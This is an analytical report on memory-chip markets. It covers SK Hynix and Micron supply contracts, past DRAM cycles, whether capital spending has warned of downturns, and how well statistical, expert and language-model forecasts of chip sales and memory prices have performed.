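SK Hynix's claim about requests has other weaknesses as a measure of need. The company was answering a question about HBM, so the figure doesn't necessarily apply to its other memory. Dong quotes the company as comparing requests with "what we can supply today". If some of those requests are for 2027 or later, part of the gap is growth that the company already plans to meet. Two designers may also request HBM for accelerators they both hope to sell to the same cloud company, which will buy only one set. The memory makers then count the same demand twice, even though neither designer has padded its order.

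Take-or-pay contracts make double ordering expensive. If the buyer in the example had signed one for 80 units with each maker, it would have to pay for 240 units but could use only half of them. SK Hynix's signed contracts are therefore much better evidence of demand than the requests it has received. Micron says its customers wanted to sign for more than it would agree to supply. If they would have accepted the same terms for the extra volume, their offers are stronger evidence than ordinary requests, though only Micron knows how firm those offers were.

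Contracts for large buyers can also encourage double ordering by small ones. A module maker that sees its share of the remaining supply shrinking will probably request chips from every supplier it knows.

### Whether contracts end the cycle

Hsiao (2026), in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted business*, argues that boom and bust is giving way, for now, to something closer to a contracted business limited by supply. SK Hynix made a similar argument about its new fabs in July, saying that oversupply was unlikely because it was expanding based on confirmed demand, according to Park and Kwon (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "10여개 고객과 5년 LTA"⋯AI 메모리 공급부족 장기화 전망[컨콜종합]*.

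The contracts should reduce the risk, since a maker can plan better if it knows what half its customers will buy in 2028. But the other half of the market would then have to absorb any fall in demand. Suppose makers produce 100 units, 50 of them under contract, and demand falls to 80. If contract customers still take their 50, purchases outside the contracts drop from 50 to 30, or by 40 per cent. Contract customers that need less memory can add to the drop by first cutting their orders outside the contracts, as some Chinese cloud companies did in 2026.

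Prices under the contracts can fall a long way too. Micron's $100 billion of minimum revenue, spread over about four and a half years, comes to about $22 billion a year. The company said the agreements covered about a quarter of its revenue, and its forecast for the summer quarter implied revenue of $200 billion a year. At those prices the same memory would bring in about $50 billion a year, so the minimum price is roughly 44 per cent of the mid-2026 price.

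This estimate is rough because volumes will change over the term and the $100 billion leaves out two of the agreements. As a check, Micron's production costs were about 15 per cent of revenue, so at 44 per cent of the mid-2026 price its gross margin would be 66 per cent. On the June call, Krish Sankar, an analyst at TD Cowen, put the previous peak margin at about 62 per cent. Micron said that margins at the floor would be well above any earlier peak, which suggests that the floor is a little higher, perhaps half the mid-2026 price. The contracts would keep Micron very profitable at that level, but its revenue from them would have halved.

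A customer has a reason to break its contract only when the market price drops below the floor. Suppose the mid-2026 price is $100 and the floor is $44. The deposits and letters of credit equal 22 per cent of the minimum revenue, or about $10 a unit. If the market price falls to $30, a customer that honours the contract pays $14 a unit more than it would elsewhere, so it would be about $4 a unit better off walking away if it lost only the $10.

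The deposit alone is no longer enough once the market price drops below about $34, a fall of two-thirds. TrendForce's figures show server DRAM contract prices roughly tripling in the first half of 2026, so such a fall would only return them to their level at the end of 2025. Patel and colleagues report that DRAM prices fell by more than 60 per cent in the mid-1990s slump.

Micron could still sue for the remaining money, but if it wanted the customer's next order, it might prefer to renegotiate, for example by accepting a lower price in return for a longer contract. That would preserve the contracted volume but not the contracted revenue.

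Most of Micron's large agreements end in December 2030, and a five-year contract that SK Hynix signed in 2026 would typically run out in 2031. By then, the fabs that makers are now building should be at full output. If memory is plentiful, customers will have much more bargaining power when they negotiate new contracts.

### The record of earlier contracts

Public evidence that customers broke supply commitments in the slumps of 2018–2019 and 2022–2023 is mostly indirect. Patel and colleagues attribute the earlier slump to new supply and to cloud companies buying less while customers used up their stocks, but they name no contract that a customer broke. By early 2023, after the pandemic rush, the industry had 31 weeks of unsold memory, so customers had not kept buying for the years their orders covered. Makers and customers may have renegotiated some contracts privately, since neither has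 much reason to publicise the changes.

Earlier agreements may also have committed customers to little. In March 2026 Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said the new long-term agreements were "different from prior LTAs" and contained specific commitments over several years, according to MarketBeat (2026). If the older ones were short or vague about volume, customers could order less without breaking them. SK Hynix's deposits and price ranges serve the same purpose as Micron's. Money Today (2026) reports that SK Hynix wanted pricing that could handle volatility better than a single fixed method.

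This is a reasonable reply to the objection that the new contracts will fail because memory agreements did not prevent earlier slumps. It also means the makers cannot point to a past slump in which contracts like these held. Large customers signed the new contracts during a severe shortage, and none of those customers has yet had to pay well above the market price under them.

### Whether the buyers could pay

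The largest cloud companies could probably afford their minimum purchases even if AI revenue fell short of expectations. Suppose SK Hynix's contracts cover half its output and set minimum prices at 44 per cent of current prices, the same as the estimate for Micron. At SK Hynix's third-quarter rate of sales, its customers would owe about $70 billion a year. Micron's $22 billion would bring the total to about $90 billion, roughly a tenth of what cloud companies may spend on capital projects in 2026. The largest cloud companies would be more likely to seek better terms than to default.

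AI companies that rely on investors' money are a greater risk, because they could lose revenue growth and funding at the same time. Park and Kwon report that by July some people were also worried about circular financing, in which Nvidia and other AI companies help pay for data centres that then buy their chips. Such a project's demand for memory is real, but it depends partly on the seller's willingness to keep lending. SK Hynix replied on its July call that some big technology companies were leasing out data centres to earn money from what they had already built, and that more efficient AI models would let the same equipment serve more users. That would help the buyers pay, but it could also reduce their need for new memory.

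A maker can normally resell the memory that one failed customer does not take. In an AI downturn, many customers would want to buy less at once, and the maker would have to resell the memory they didn't take when prices were lowest. Micron would also have to return deposits to the customers that had kept their promises, possibly after spending the cash on new fabs.

Investors do not seem to regard the contracts as a guarantee. Ganglani (2026), in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, reports that SK Hynix's shares rose 10.9 per cent on the day of the October call but remained just over 50 per cent below their mid-year peak because investors feared a slowdown in AI spending. A day earlier, the Bank of Korea had estimated that South Korean exports could fall as much as $100 billion short of earlier forecasts if large US technology companies curbed infrastructure spending.

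## What capital spending did before past downturns

Investors who distrust the new contracts often have earlier booms in mind, when memory makers also reported record profits and expanded shortly before prices collapsed. DRAM has gone through four such cycles since the early 1990s. Analysts cite them as evidence that a surge in capital spending leads to a surplus a year or two later, and that a cut means a slump is coming. The history gives some support to the first claim, but cuts have usually come after prices had already begun to fall.

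### When each boom turned

The table gives the first quarter of decline for each measure, except for shares, where it gives the peak.

| Cycle | DRAM prices | Makers' revenue | Capital spending | Memory shares | Spending cut relative to price fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993–1996 | Q1 1996 | Q1 1996 (all chips) | Q2 1996 (equipment sales) | – | 1 quarter later |
| 2009–2011 | Q3 2010 | Q4 2010 | Q4 2010 | – | 1 quarter later |
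| 2016–2019 | Q4 2018 | Q4 2018 (SK Hynix's profit) | Q3 2018 to Q1 2019 | May 2018 (Micron) | 1 quarter earlier to 1 later |
| 2020–2023 | Q1 2022 at the latest | Q3 2022 (first steep fall) | Q3 to Q4 2022 | Early 2022 (Micron) | At least 2 quarters later |

Windows PCs drove the boom of the 1990s. Patel and colleagues report that the memory in an average PC rose from 1–2 megabytes to 4–8. Prices peaked in late 1995, then fell by 51 per cent in 1996 and 65 per cent in 1997, according to *Every Memory Cycle Ends the Same. Until It Doesn't* (UncoverAlpha, 2026), a blog post by an investor who owns shares in Samsung and SK Hynix. The Christian Science Monitor's *Memory-Chip Prices Rebound a Little Bit After 80 Percent Drop* gives a much larger fall for 1996, perhaps because it compares the highest and lowest prices rather than yearly averages. DRAM revenue fell by nearly 40 per cent in 1996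 while the rest of the chip market grew by 6 per cent, according to Dataquest figures in *DRAM market down* (2002).

The next boom began in the second half of 2009. Makers had cut investment sharply during the financial crisis, and demand for memory from smartphones and early cloud data centres then exceeded supply. But PC sales disappointed in 2010. The average contract price of a standard PC memory module fell from $46 in the second quarter to $40 in the third (DRAMeXchange, *WW DRAM revenue merely increase 3.4% in 3Q10*, 2010). Revenue still rose that quarter because makers produced 15 per cent more. In the fourth quarter the module price dropped to $24 and revenue fell by 20 per cent (TrendForce, *Worldwide DRAM revenue declined by 20% in 4Q10*, 2011). By November 2011 the module cost $10.25 (Tom's Hardware, *2 GB DDR3 Modules Drop to $10 Contract Price*).

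Patel and colleagues misdescribe the 2010 price. They write that "DDR3 2Gb", which would mean a two-gigabit chip, fell from about $46.50 to $25. DV Hardware's *DRAM prices continue to drop* (2010) and DIGITIMES show that these prices were for a two-gigabyte module, which holds eight times as much. TrendForce's *2H’Dec. DRAM contract price declined 10% to US$0.9/1Gb* (2010) equates an $18 module with chips at $0.97 per gigabit. At that rate, the module's 16 gigabits would cost about $15.50, leaving $2.50 for the circuit board and assembly. Subtracting the same $2.50 from the $46.50 peak gives a chip price of about $2.75 per gigabit, or $5.50 for a two-gigabit chip.

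The 46 per cent fall is correct, but the mistake distorts comparisons of price levels. In September 2026, the contract price of a 16-gigabit chip was $48, or $3 per gigabit, slightly above the 2010 peak before adjusting for inflation. The misquoted figure would make the 2010 price look nearly eight times as high as the 2026 price.

By 2016 the industry had shrunk to three large makers. Demand from cloud companies' servers and from phones rose while makers were shifting some production from DRAM to NAND. The average price of a DRAM chip reached $6.79 in August 2018, up 165 per cent in two years, according to IC Insights' *DRAM Market Braces For Slower Growth* (2018). Prices began to fall in the fourth quarter as cloud companies slowed their purchases.

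Micron's shares peaked at about $64 in May 2018 and had fallen 56 per cent by December. UncoverAlpha says the shares peaked about two quarters before Micron's revenue, which it says peaked in the last quarter of calendar 2018. That date is probably a mix-up with Micron's fiscal fourth quarter, which ended in August. If so, the shares peaked only about one quarter before revenue.

DRAM prices were still falling at the end of 2020 and next peaked in 2021, after the pandemic increased demand for PCs and servers and customers over-ordered. TrendForce estimated that DRAM revenue fell 28.8 per cent in the third quarter of 2022 and another 32.5 per cent in the fourth, to $12.3 billion, according to the hardware news site TechPowerUp. Revenue therefore halved in six months, from about $25.5 billion in the second quarter. Micron's shares peaked after memory prices did but some months before revenue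 collapsed, and fell from about $98 early in 2022 to $49 near the end of the year.

### Cuts usually followed the fall in prices

In 1996, equipment sales turned down one quarter after chip sales, according to the market-research firm VLSI Research, quoted in *After the rude shock of 1996, equipment sales seen flat in `97* (Dunn, 1997). Chipmakers cancelled few orders, and suppliers had started the year with a large backlog. By November, North American suppliers' monthly sales were less than half their peak.

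McClean (1998) reports in *1998 capital spending trends* that chipmakers' capital spending reached a record $43.1 billion in 1996 and fell by 12 per cent the following year. Anyone relying on these annual totals would have learned of the downturn about a year after prices began to fall.

Memory-chip makers were still raising their budgets in 2010 just before prices fell. TrendForce's *DRAM vendors continue to have pofit performance in 2010-2011* (30 June 2010) reported that Samsung planned to increase its memory budget from 5.5 trillion won to 9 trillion, and that Hynix, now SK Hynix, had raised its total budget by a third. DIGITIMES reported that contract prices for the main type of DRAM fell by about 2 per cent in the second half of July.

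Over the next four months the plans changed. TrendForce's *2011 DRAM industry outlook* (2010) reported in November that Samsung would adjust its plans for a new fab to market conditions, that Powerchip of Taiwan was cutting its budget by 20 per cent, and that Elpida of Japan was reducing commodity DRAM production. By February, TrendForce put the industry's DRAM spending for 2011 at $6.8 billion, down from $12 billion in 2010.

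Events in 2018 partly support the claim that cuts in capital spending warn of a downturn. IC Insights wrote that Samsung and SK Hynix had reportedly deferred some expansion in the third quarter because they expected customers to buy less. DRAM prices were still close to their peak at the time. But NAND prices had already fallen that year, and chipmakers hear about their customers' plans long before outsiders do.

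The larger cuts came once DRAM prices were falling. SEMI's *Dark clouds appear in sunny skies* describes memory makers putting equipment orders on hold as prices softened in the fourth quarter. In December 2018 Micron lowered its fiscal 2019 budget from about $10.5 billion to between $9 billion and $9.5 billion. In January 2019 SK Hynix said it would spend about 40 per cent less on equipment that year. Total shipments of chips and of equipment were also both about 9 per cent lower in December 2018 than a year earlier, according to SEMI's *Global Growth Slows in Fourth Quarter*.

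The delay was longer in 2022. Micron announced a cut in capital spending of about 30 per cent at the end of September, and SK Hynix announced a cut of more than half in late October, when prices had been falling for at least two quarters. In December, *Samsung Backstabs The DRAM Cartel* (Patel and Ahmad, 2022) described an industry rushing to cut its building plans while Samsung held out. Aasholm finds that the makers' combined spending eventually fell below the level needed to maintain existing capacity.

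A cut in spending is therefore a poor early warning of a slump. At best it came a quarter before DRAM prices fell, and Micron's share price had started falling before that. Makers often cut spending to stop a price fall already under way. IC Insights' *Memory Forecast to Account for 43% of Total 2019 Semi Spending* (2019) explains that year's cuts this way.

Spending cuts have been more useful as a sign of the next shortage. McClean blames the shortage of the mid-1990s on low spending from 1989 to 1993. Makers entered the booms of 2009 and 2021 after periods of low investment, and their DRAM spending in 2016 was slightly less than they needed to increase bit supply by 20 per cent a year. 24/7 Wall St.'s *The Semiconductor Upcycle Is Being Driven by Memory Pricing, Not Unit Growth* (2026) traces the current shortage partly to the cuts that began in 2022.

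Makers cut spending in every slump, and every slump so far has ended, so it is unsurprising that shortages followed the cuts. The gap between the first cuts and the next shortage ranged from roughly one to five years. An analyst who saw makers cutting could reasonably expect a shortage eventually but could not predict its timing.

### Whether surges in spending gave warning

Capital spending is a sign of a coming surplus only if it rises sharply before prices fall, and early enough for the new capacity to help cause the fall. It met that standard reasonably well in two of the four cycles.

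| Cycle | What spending did beforehand | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| 1993–1996 | Equipment sales rose by 76.6 per cent in 1995 | Up to a year |
| 2009–2011 | Samsung and Hynix raised their budgets by June 2010 | About a month |
| 2016–2019 | DRAM spending rose by 81 per cent in 2017 and about 45 per cent in 2018 | More than a year |
| 2020–2023 | Makers expanded cautiously | None |

Growth in equipment sales was a better warning in the 1990s than the two statistics people usually quote. Patel and colleagues count roughly 50 plans for new fabs in 1995 and 1996. But according to McClean, a fab takes 18 to 24 months to build and start, so even one announced in January 1995 would probably not have produced anything before mid-1996, when prices had already been falling for months. The fabs that helped start the fall must mostly have been under way in 1994, and those in the widely quoted count more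 likely deepened the slump in 1997.

The other statistic is capital spending, which exceeded 30 per cent of chip output. McClean calculates that it reached 32 per cent of sales in 1996, compared with the 21 or 22 per cent needed to keep up with demand. This also came too late to serve as a warning of the surplus, which began in January of that year.

Falling revenue explains part of the jump. VLSI Research's figures show spending on equipment alone rising from 20.1 per cent of chip sales in 1995 to 25.9 per cent in 1996. Equipment sales grew by about 15 per cent in 1996, so if chip revenue had stayed level, the share would have been about 23 per cent. Even the 1995 figure was above the usual range of 15 to 18 per cent that Johnson (1997) gives in *The equipment industry*. An analyst in 1995 could have seen that the ratio was unusually high, but it was still well below its eventual peak.

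The extra supply in 2010 came mainly from node migration, which was already in progress. The new buildings could not have caused that year's fall in prices, which began more than a year before Samsung's additional lines were due to start producing chips in the fourth quarter of 2011.

The boom of 2016–2018 fits the claim best. IC Insights' *DRAM Capex to Plunge 28% in 2019 After Huge Outlays in 2017-18* (2019) puts DRAM spending in 2018 at $23.7 billion, 32 per cent more than the $18 billion Micron thought the industry needed to increase its bit supply by 20 per cent. A slide by the chip analyst Jim Handy in *Where Are We in the Current Flash Cycle?* is titled "2017 CapEx Drives 2019 Downturn". But DRAM prices began to fall in late 2018, so the delay from mid-2017 was closer to 18 months, which matches McClean's estimate of how long a fab takes.

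Comparing NAND with DRAM gives better evidence than comparing one cycle with another. Design & Reuse's *2017 semiconductor capex forecast* reports an IC Insights forecast that makers would spend $19 billion on flash memory in 2017, up 33 per cent after a 23 per cent rise the year before, and $13 billion on DRAM and a related type of memory. NAND prices fell early in 2018, and DRAM prices fell late that year. Many servers and phones use both kinds of memory, so a difference in demand is unlikely to explain the whole gap in timing. But NAND makers were also moving to a new design that greatly increased the bits on each wafer, so some of the surplus would have appeared without the extra spending.

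The slump of 2022, the worst memory downturn in more than a decade, did not follow a comparable surge in capital spending, so an analyst who waited for a spending boom before worrying about prices would have missed it. Patel and colleagues describe makers' spending during the pandemic as cautious and selective, with more money for node migration than for new fabs. Aasholm also finds much less expansion spending in that upswing than in the one that peaked in 2018.

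The same amount of spending also adds different amounts of supply in different cycles. Micron estimated that the annual spending needed to raise the industry's DRAM bit supply by 20 per cent more than doubled between 2015 and 2018, from $8 billion to $18 billion. The most advanced processes of that time needed 80 per cent more clean-room space per wafer than before. A budget large enough to cause a glut in 2015 would have been too small to meet normal growth in 2018. The record budgets of 2026 and 2027 therefore cannot be compared directly with those of 2018.

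### Too much supply or too little demand

Factory spending can signal a coming surplus caused by new factories, but not a coming drop in demand. The four downturns are therefore a fair test of this signal only to the extent that new capacity caused them.

Supply was the main cause of the 1996–97 downturn. McClean notes that customers used 98 per cent more DRAM bits in 1997 than in 1996. If the price per bit fell by 65 per cent, revenue would still have dropped by about 31 per cent (1.98 × 0.35 = 0.69). Weak demand also contributed. Dunn mentions a weak start to 1996 and a build-up of chip stocks. Moshe Handelsman, a forecaster Dunn interviewed, said chipmakers had double- and triple-ordered equipment, which meant that some of the demand equipment suppliers were expanding to meet did not exist.

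Growing supply and falling demand both pushed DRAM prices down in 2010. Tom's Hardware's *DRAM Pricing Collapses* quotes the research firm iSuppli, which called the two a "lethal combination". Output rose by 15 per cent in the third quarter and 16 per cent in the fourth, while PC makers could not use up the memory they already had. If makers sold everything they produced, the 20 per cent fall in fourth-quarter revenue implies that the average price of all DRAM fell by about 31 per cent (0.80 ÷ 1.16 = 0.69). The PC module price fell by 40 per cent, which suggests that prices of memory for phones and servers fell less.

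The 2018 downturn may not have been a simple case of overbuilding. IC Insights reports that DRAM bit volume grew by only 13 per cent that year, well below the 20 per cent that makers considered normal. On that figure, the extra spending had not yet produced unusual growth in supply when prices turned, so cloud companies' slower purchases must account for much of the fall. But if the figure counts bits sold rather than bits produced, weak demand would have lowered it, and some of the shortfall would have been in the makers' own stocks.

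IC Insights forecast growth of 17 per cent for 2019, still below normal. Weak demand probably started the 2018 fall, and new capacity probably slowed the recovery. If so, the 2017 spending surge preceded the downturn but was not its main cause, and a similar surge might have done much less damage if demand had been steadier.

Falling demand was the main cause of the 2022 downturn. TrendForce says buyers' demand froze in the third quarter and makers' stocks quickly built up. Customers already had large stocks from over-ordering, and consumers were buying fewer devices. The makers had not built many new fabs.

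The crash of 2007–2008, which lies outside the four cycles, shows how hard it can be to separate the two causes. Evertiq reported at the time that Hynix had raised its capital spending from $1.46 billion in 2004 to $4.38 billion in 2006, or 55 per cent of its sales. Nanya's was heading for nearly 100 per cent of sales in 2007. On those figures alone, high spending correctly signalled a downturn. But a global financial crisis followed. Chip History's *The DRAM crash of 2008* argues that analysts could not reasonably have foreseen it, and notes that prices per bit fell by at least half in two consecutive years. A surplus was probably coming anyway, but nobody can say how much smaller it would have been without the crisis.

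### How much four cycles can prove

Spending gave a useful warning before two of the four downturns. If a worthless signal had a 50 per cent chance of appearing before any given downturn, it would appear before at least two of the four about 69 per cent of the time, and before all four one time in sixteen. The 50 per cent figure is an assumption. Makers raise their spending in most booms, so the true chance of a coincidence could easily be higher.

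The length of the lead also depends on which dates an analyst chooses. The analyst can count from the first increase in a budget, the year of fastest growth or the peak, and can compare that date with spot prices, contract prices or revenue. For 2018, these choices change the lead from nearly two years to a negative number. Anyone who picks the dates after seeing the outcome can usually find a lead that looks convincing.

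The four cycles also differed from one another. About 20 significant makers competed in the mid-1990s, compared with three large ones after 2016. Three makers can respond to falling orders faster than 20, but one that refuses to cut, as Samsung did in 2022, affects the market much more. None of these cycles included contracts with large deposits and minimum prices, or HBM in anything near today's volumes.

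The choice of cycles creates a further bias, because all four ended in a slump. They can't show how often a surge in spending leads to a downturn, which is what an investor needs to know when makers double their budgets. To estimate that, an analyst would have to list every large increase in memory spending since the 1970s, including any after which customers bought the extra chips and no slump followed.

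## How well forecasts from these signals have done

Four downturns are too few to test a signal properly, but industry bodies publish chip sales every month, and statisticians can use those figures to check which measures improve a forecast. Most of their studies cover all chips, though, and memory made up only 27 per cent of chip revenue in 2025 (Gartner, 2026). Analysts have also made enough dated predictions about memory since 2021 to make their record worth checking.

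### Which measures help predict chip sales

The usual starting point is a test devised by the economist Clive Granger. One series "Granger-causes" another if its past values improve a forecast that already uses the other's own past. To find out whether equipment orders help predict chip sales, a researcher estimates this equation from monthly data:

salesₜ = a + b₁salesₜ₋₁ + … + bₖsalesₜ₋ₖ + c₁ordersₜ₋₁ + … + cₖordersₜ₋ₖ + error

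If the c terms are statistically indistinguishable from zero, adding orders doesn't improve a forecast based on past sales. Otherwise orders pass the test, but that doesn't mean they cause sales. Chipmakers may order machines because customers have told them about planned purchases. A pass also doesn't mean that heavy orders predict a slump, because orders would also pass if they predicted higher sales.

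Chow and Choy (2006), in *Forecasting the Global Electronics Cycle with Leading Indicators*, ran this test on measures of expectations, orders, inventories and prices. They then combined the measures in a vector autoregression, a set of equations that predicts each variable from the recent values of all of them. Their best version forecast world chip sales more accurately than either a model of past sales alone or one that used a composite index of the indicators. It also predicted the turning points of the technology boom and bust around 2000.

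That version was Bayesian, which helps because a VAR has so many coefficients. A Bayesian VAR starts by assuming that most of them are near zero and moves them only as far as the data justify. Liu (2007), in *Forecasting the semiconductor industry cycles by bootstrap prediction intervals*, fitted a VAR with 11 variables to 92 months of US data. With two months of lags, each equation in such a model would have 23 coefficients (11 × 2, plus a constant) and about 90 observations, so it would fit some of the noise. Liu's model still beat the other VARs in the study in forecasts up to 24 months ahead, but 92 months covers only about two chip cycles.

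These comparisons are out of sample, meaning that the researcher fits each model only to the earlier data, uses it to forecast the later months and measures the error. If models were judged on the same data they were fitted to, the most complicated one would nearly always look best.

Liu and Weng (2018), in *On predicting the semiconductor industry cycle*, use a statistical method to choose predictors instead of choosing them by hand. In a 2014 conference version, Liu started with 70 candidates. Each subset of these is a possible model, giving about 10²¹ in total, and the method weights each model by how well the data support it. A predictor's inclusion probability is the total weight of the models that contain it. For example, if three models have weights of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, and inventories appear in the first and third, their inclusion probability is 70 per cent.

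At medium and long horizons, the weighted average of the models' forecasts beat a random walk, which carries the latest value forward. It also beat a model of the industry's own past growth, even though that model had accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in the historical data.

Aubry and Renou-Maissant (2014), in *Semiconductor industry cycles*, compared out-of-sample forecasts from a wide range of models at several horizons. Bayesian models again did better than ordinary VARs and models that used only past sales. For turning points, the study recommends Markov-switching models, which treat the market as being in one of several states, such as boom or slump, and estimate the chance of moving between them.

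In the basic version of the model, a boom's chance of ending in the next month does not depend on how long it has lasted. If that chance is 5 per cent, booms last 20 months on average, but a boom that has already lasted 20 months still has a 5 per cent chance of ending in the next one. The model detects a turn from a run of weak sales, so in practice it is closer to a coincident indicator than a leading one.

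### Whether capital spending is one of them

The evidence for capital spending is weaker than for orders, inventories and prices. A 2004 version of Chow and Choy's paper included investment among its leading indicators. Its model forecast better than past sales alone, but only as well as the composite index. The 2006 version left investment out of its indicators and did better than both. It also changed the method, so the improvement doesn't prove that investment failed as a predictor, but it suggests that good forecasts are possible without it.

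In *Investigating the semiconductor industry cycles*, Aubry and Renou-Maissant had earlier compared chip sales with equipment orders, inventories, chip companies' share prices and other variables. They found that short-run relationships often ran in both directions. This makes sense if strong sales lead chipmakers to buy machines and the extra output later affects sales. It also makes equipment orders hard to use as an independent warning.

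Before the 2018 downturn, growth in memory makers' equipment spending and growth in memory sales both peaked in the fourth quarter of 2017, according to SEMI. Both peaks came a year before DRAM prices fell, but an analyst who already followed sales would have gained no extra warning from following spending.

Rhines (2012), who then ran the chip-design software company Mentor Graphics, argued in *Predictable semiconductor cycle ahead?* that capital investment makes supply predictable, while demand depends on the wider economy. A sales forecast needs both, which is a good reason not to expect better forecasts from investment alone.

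Dollar sales are also an awkward test of a supply signal. If new fabs raise output by 20 per cent and prices fall by 17 per cent, revenue stays almost the same (1.20 × 0.83 ≈ 1.00), even though the shortage may be over. Capital spending could therefore predict memory prices better than these studies of chip sales suggest.

### Industry experts against statistical models

Memory makers might be expected to forecast better than outsiders because they know their own order books and building plans. *Human Vs. Machines* (Steinmeister and Pauly, 2024) compared industry insiders' forecasts with those of statistical models. The insiders were experts from member companies of World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS), which collects its members' sales figures. These experts meet every May and November to agree on forecasts.

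The test covered monthly sales in 110 product categories from January 2018 to August 2023, a period that included two memory downturns. Steinmeister and Pauly first fitted each model to data up to the end of 2017 and forecast the next three months, then added new data and repeated this. The models used only each category's own past sales, without data on factory spending, inventories or customers.

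| Error of the best model (experts = 100) | Forecasting three months ahead | With one more month of sales data |
|---|---|---|
| Average percentage error | 109 | 61 |
| Average absolute error | 117 | 72 |
| Average squared error, which penalises large misses | 133 | 64 |

The experts' forecasts were more accurate when the models had data only up to the end of the previous quarter. But the experts meet around the middle of the quarter they are forecasting, when they probably already know their own sales for its first month. When the models had that month's data too, they were much more accurate than the experts, and their squared error fell from 133 to 64. Knowing one of the three months should cut the squared error by only about a third, to 89, so the extra month alone doesn't explain the whole drop.

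Recent sales data therefore seem more useful than inside knowledge for forecasting the current quarter. This is only weak evidence about capital spending, whose effect on supply takes a year or more to appear. The experts also met only 11 times in the test period, and an average over 110 categories may not reflect how well anyone predicted the two memory slumps.

### Forecasting memory prices from the news

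Google researchers Tan, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested longer-range forecasts of memory prices in *SEER*. Their system uses a language model to read past prices, search for relevant news and predict the price in each of the next six or nine months. During a learning period, the system compares its predictions with actual prices and writes rules about what moves them. The researchers then freeze the rules and test the system on later months.

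The learning period ran from February 2024 to May 2025 and the test period from May 2025 to June 2026. The table gives the average error across 20 memory products, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the language model.

| Method | Six-month forecasts | Nine-month forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| SEER | $240 | $292 |
| The same language model with an ordinary news search | $288 | $373 |
| The same language model with past prices only | $377 | $422 |
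| Best of 15 other forecasting methods | $294 | $318 |

News clearly improved the forecasts, and the learned rules improved them further. SEER's advantage was less consistent with other language models. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, its six-month error was $303, slightly worse than the $296 from an ordinary news search.

The errors are still large. A 64 GB DDR5 module cost about $230 in May 2025, and a 128 GB one cost about $875 in June. The average error can't be converted into a percentage because it covers both cheap and expensive products, but an error of $240 would trouble a company budgeting for either module.

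In May 2025, SEER forecast that the price of the 64 GB module would rise by a factor of 1.78 in the next quarter and 1.43 in the one after, from $230 to about $585. The forecast was based on evidence that HBM production was squeezing the supply of ordinary memory, including SK Hynix's decision to speed up work at its M15X fab because Nvidia wanted HBM4 sooner. SEER thus used a factory expansion as evidence that prices would rise, which was correct over that horizon. The forecast did not address whether the same fab might later contribute to a surplus.

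The test period lay entirely within one upswing, so the results don't show whether SEER could predict a downturn. Almost any method that forecast large price rises would have done well. Models that learned from prices alone had little chance of predicting those rises, because the 64 GB module had stayed between $211 and $230 for the previous nine months. The prices of the 20 products also tend to rise and fall together, so the 246 test forecasts are much less informative than 246 independent ones.

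Tan and colleagues took their prices from Pangoly and PCPartPicker, two websites that track retail prices. These can behave differently from the contract prices that determine most of the memory makers' revenue. The language model's training data may also have included the 2025 surge, which filtering the news by date would not prevent. However, the model did poorly without news, which suggests that it wasn't simply reproducing memorized prices.

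### Scoring published forecasts

Analysts' public calls can be wrong about direction, timing or size, and some of these mistakes cost investors more than others. An investor who sells a year before a crash may still come out ahead, but not one who sells before prices triple. The table shows scores for seven calls, including two by the investment bank Morgan Stanley.

| Date | Forecast | What happened | Score |
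|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Morgan Stanley: the memory upswing is nearing its end | DRAM prices were falling by early 2022 | Right direction, somewhat early |
| September 2024 | Morgan Stanley: ordinary DRAM will weaken and HBM will be in surplus in 2025 | DRAM prices softened for about six months, but HBM stayed scarce | Briefly right on DRAM, wrong on HBM |
| October 2024 | Handy: the market may peak by the end of the year and decline until autumn 2025 | Prices dipped, then surged from May 2025 | Right about a pause, wrong about its length |
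| Autumn 2024 | WSTS: lower memory revenue in 2025 than it had forecast in spring | WSTS had raised its forecast again by autumn 2025 | Revised in the wrong direction |
| November 2025 | TrendForce: modest growth in makers' spending in 2026, with little effect on supply | Spending rose much faster, with little effect on supply | Wrong on spending, right on supply |
| December 2025 | Handy: negative outlook for 2026 | Server DRAM contract prices tripled by mid-2026 | Wrong direction |
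| December 2025 | Aasholm: chip revenue will peak that quarter if the usual cycle holds | Gartner expects revenue to nearly double in 2026 | The usual cycle did not hold |

Morgan Stanley's 2021 report, *Memory – Winter Is Coming*, argued that price growth was close to its peak and that supply was catching up with demand. DRAM prices started falling within about half a year, but memory makers' revenue held up for about a year.

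The two warnings from autumn 2024 look badly wrong in hindsight, but they had some basis. In Tan and colleagues' data, the price of a 64 GB module fell 7.6 per cent, from $228 in October 2024 to $211 in April 2025. By May it was back above its October level. DRAM prices fell by half or more in past downturns, so this was a pause in the upswing. Morgan Stanley's second report, *Winter Looms*, was further off on HBM, since the leading accelerator designers were using almost all of it by late 2025.

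Handy reached his 2024 projection by plotting the cycle then under way over those of 2017 and 2021. Blocks and Files' *Analyst warns of memory oversupply from AI server demand* reports that the two earlier cycles matched to within two months. If the new cycle followed them, it was in month 18 and would peak in month 21. Handy said this method was less scientific than his firm's usual forecasts. Two similar cycles could easily be a coincidence. Handy also pointed out that the causes of demand-driven cycles are very hard to predict.

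A year later, Handy's reasons for pessimism had more to do with AI. In Electronic Design's *What Happens When Hyperscalers Take Their Foot Off the Accelerator?* (2025), he calculated that six large technology companies had raised their capital spending from 12–15 per cent of revenue to 25 per cent. He expected investors to force a pause, after which DRAM prices could fall to production cost in about two quarters. Instead, the companies spent far more in 2026. A buyer of server memory who took his advice and waited until the third quarter would have paid about three and a half times as much.

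Handy acknowledged that he might be "very wrong" about 2026. His claim that memory would collapse if cloud companies cut back is still untested, because they have not cut back on that scale. He also wrote that "the timing is hard to predict, but the outcome is unavoidable", a forecast that nobody can score because it has no date by which it could fail.

The same article describes four WSTS forecasts of 2025 memory revenue, made between spring 2024 and autumn 2025. The forecasts fell and then rose again. Memory makers had agreed on these figures, but their inside knowledge did not help them foresee the surge. They probably reacted to the softer prices of late 2024, as the analysts did.

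Aasholm (2025), in *The deconstruction of a Semiconductor Cycle*, applied the rule that chip cycles last 16 quarters but questioned whether the cycle still existed. In August, Gartner forecast that total chip revenue would rise from $809 billion in 2025 to $1,555 billion in 2026. Even without memory, it expected revenue to grow by 22 per cent.

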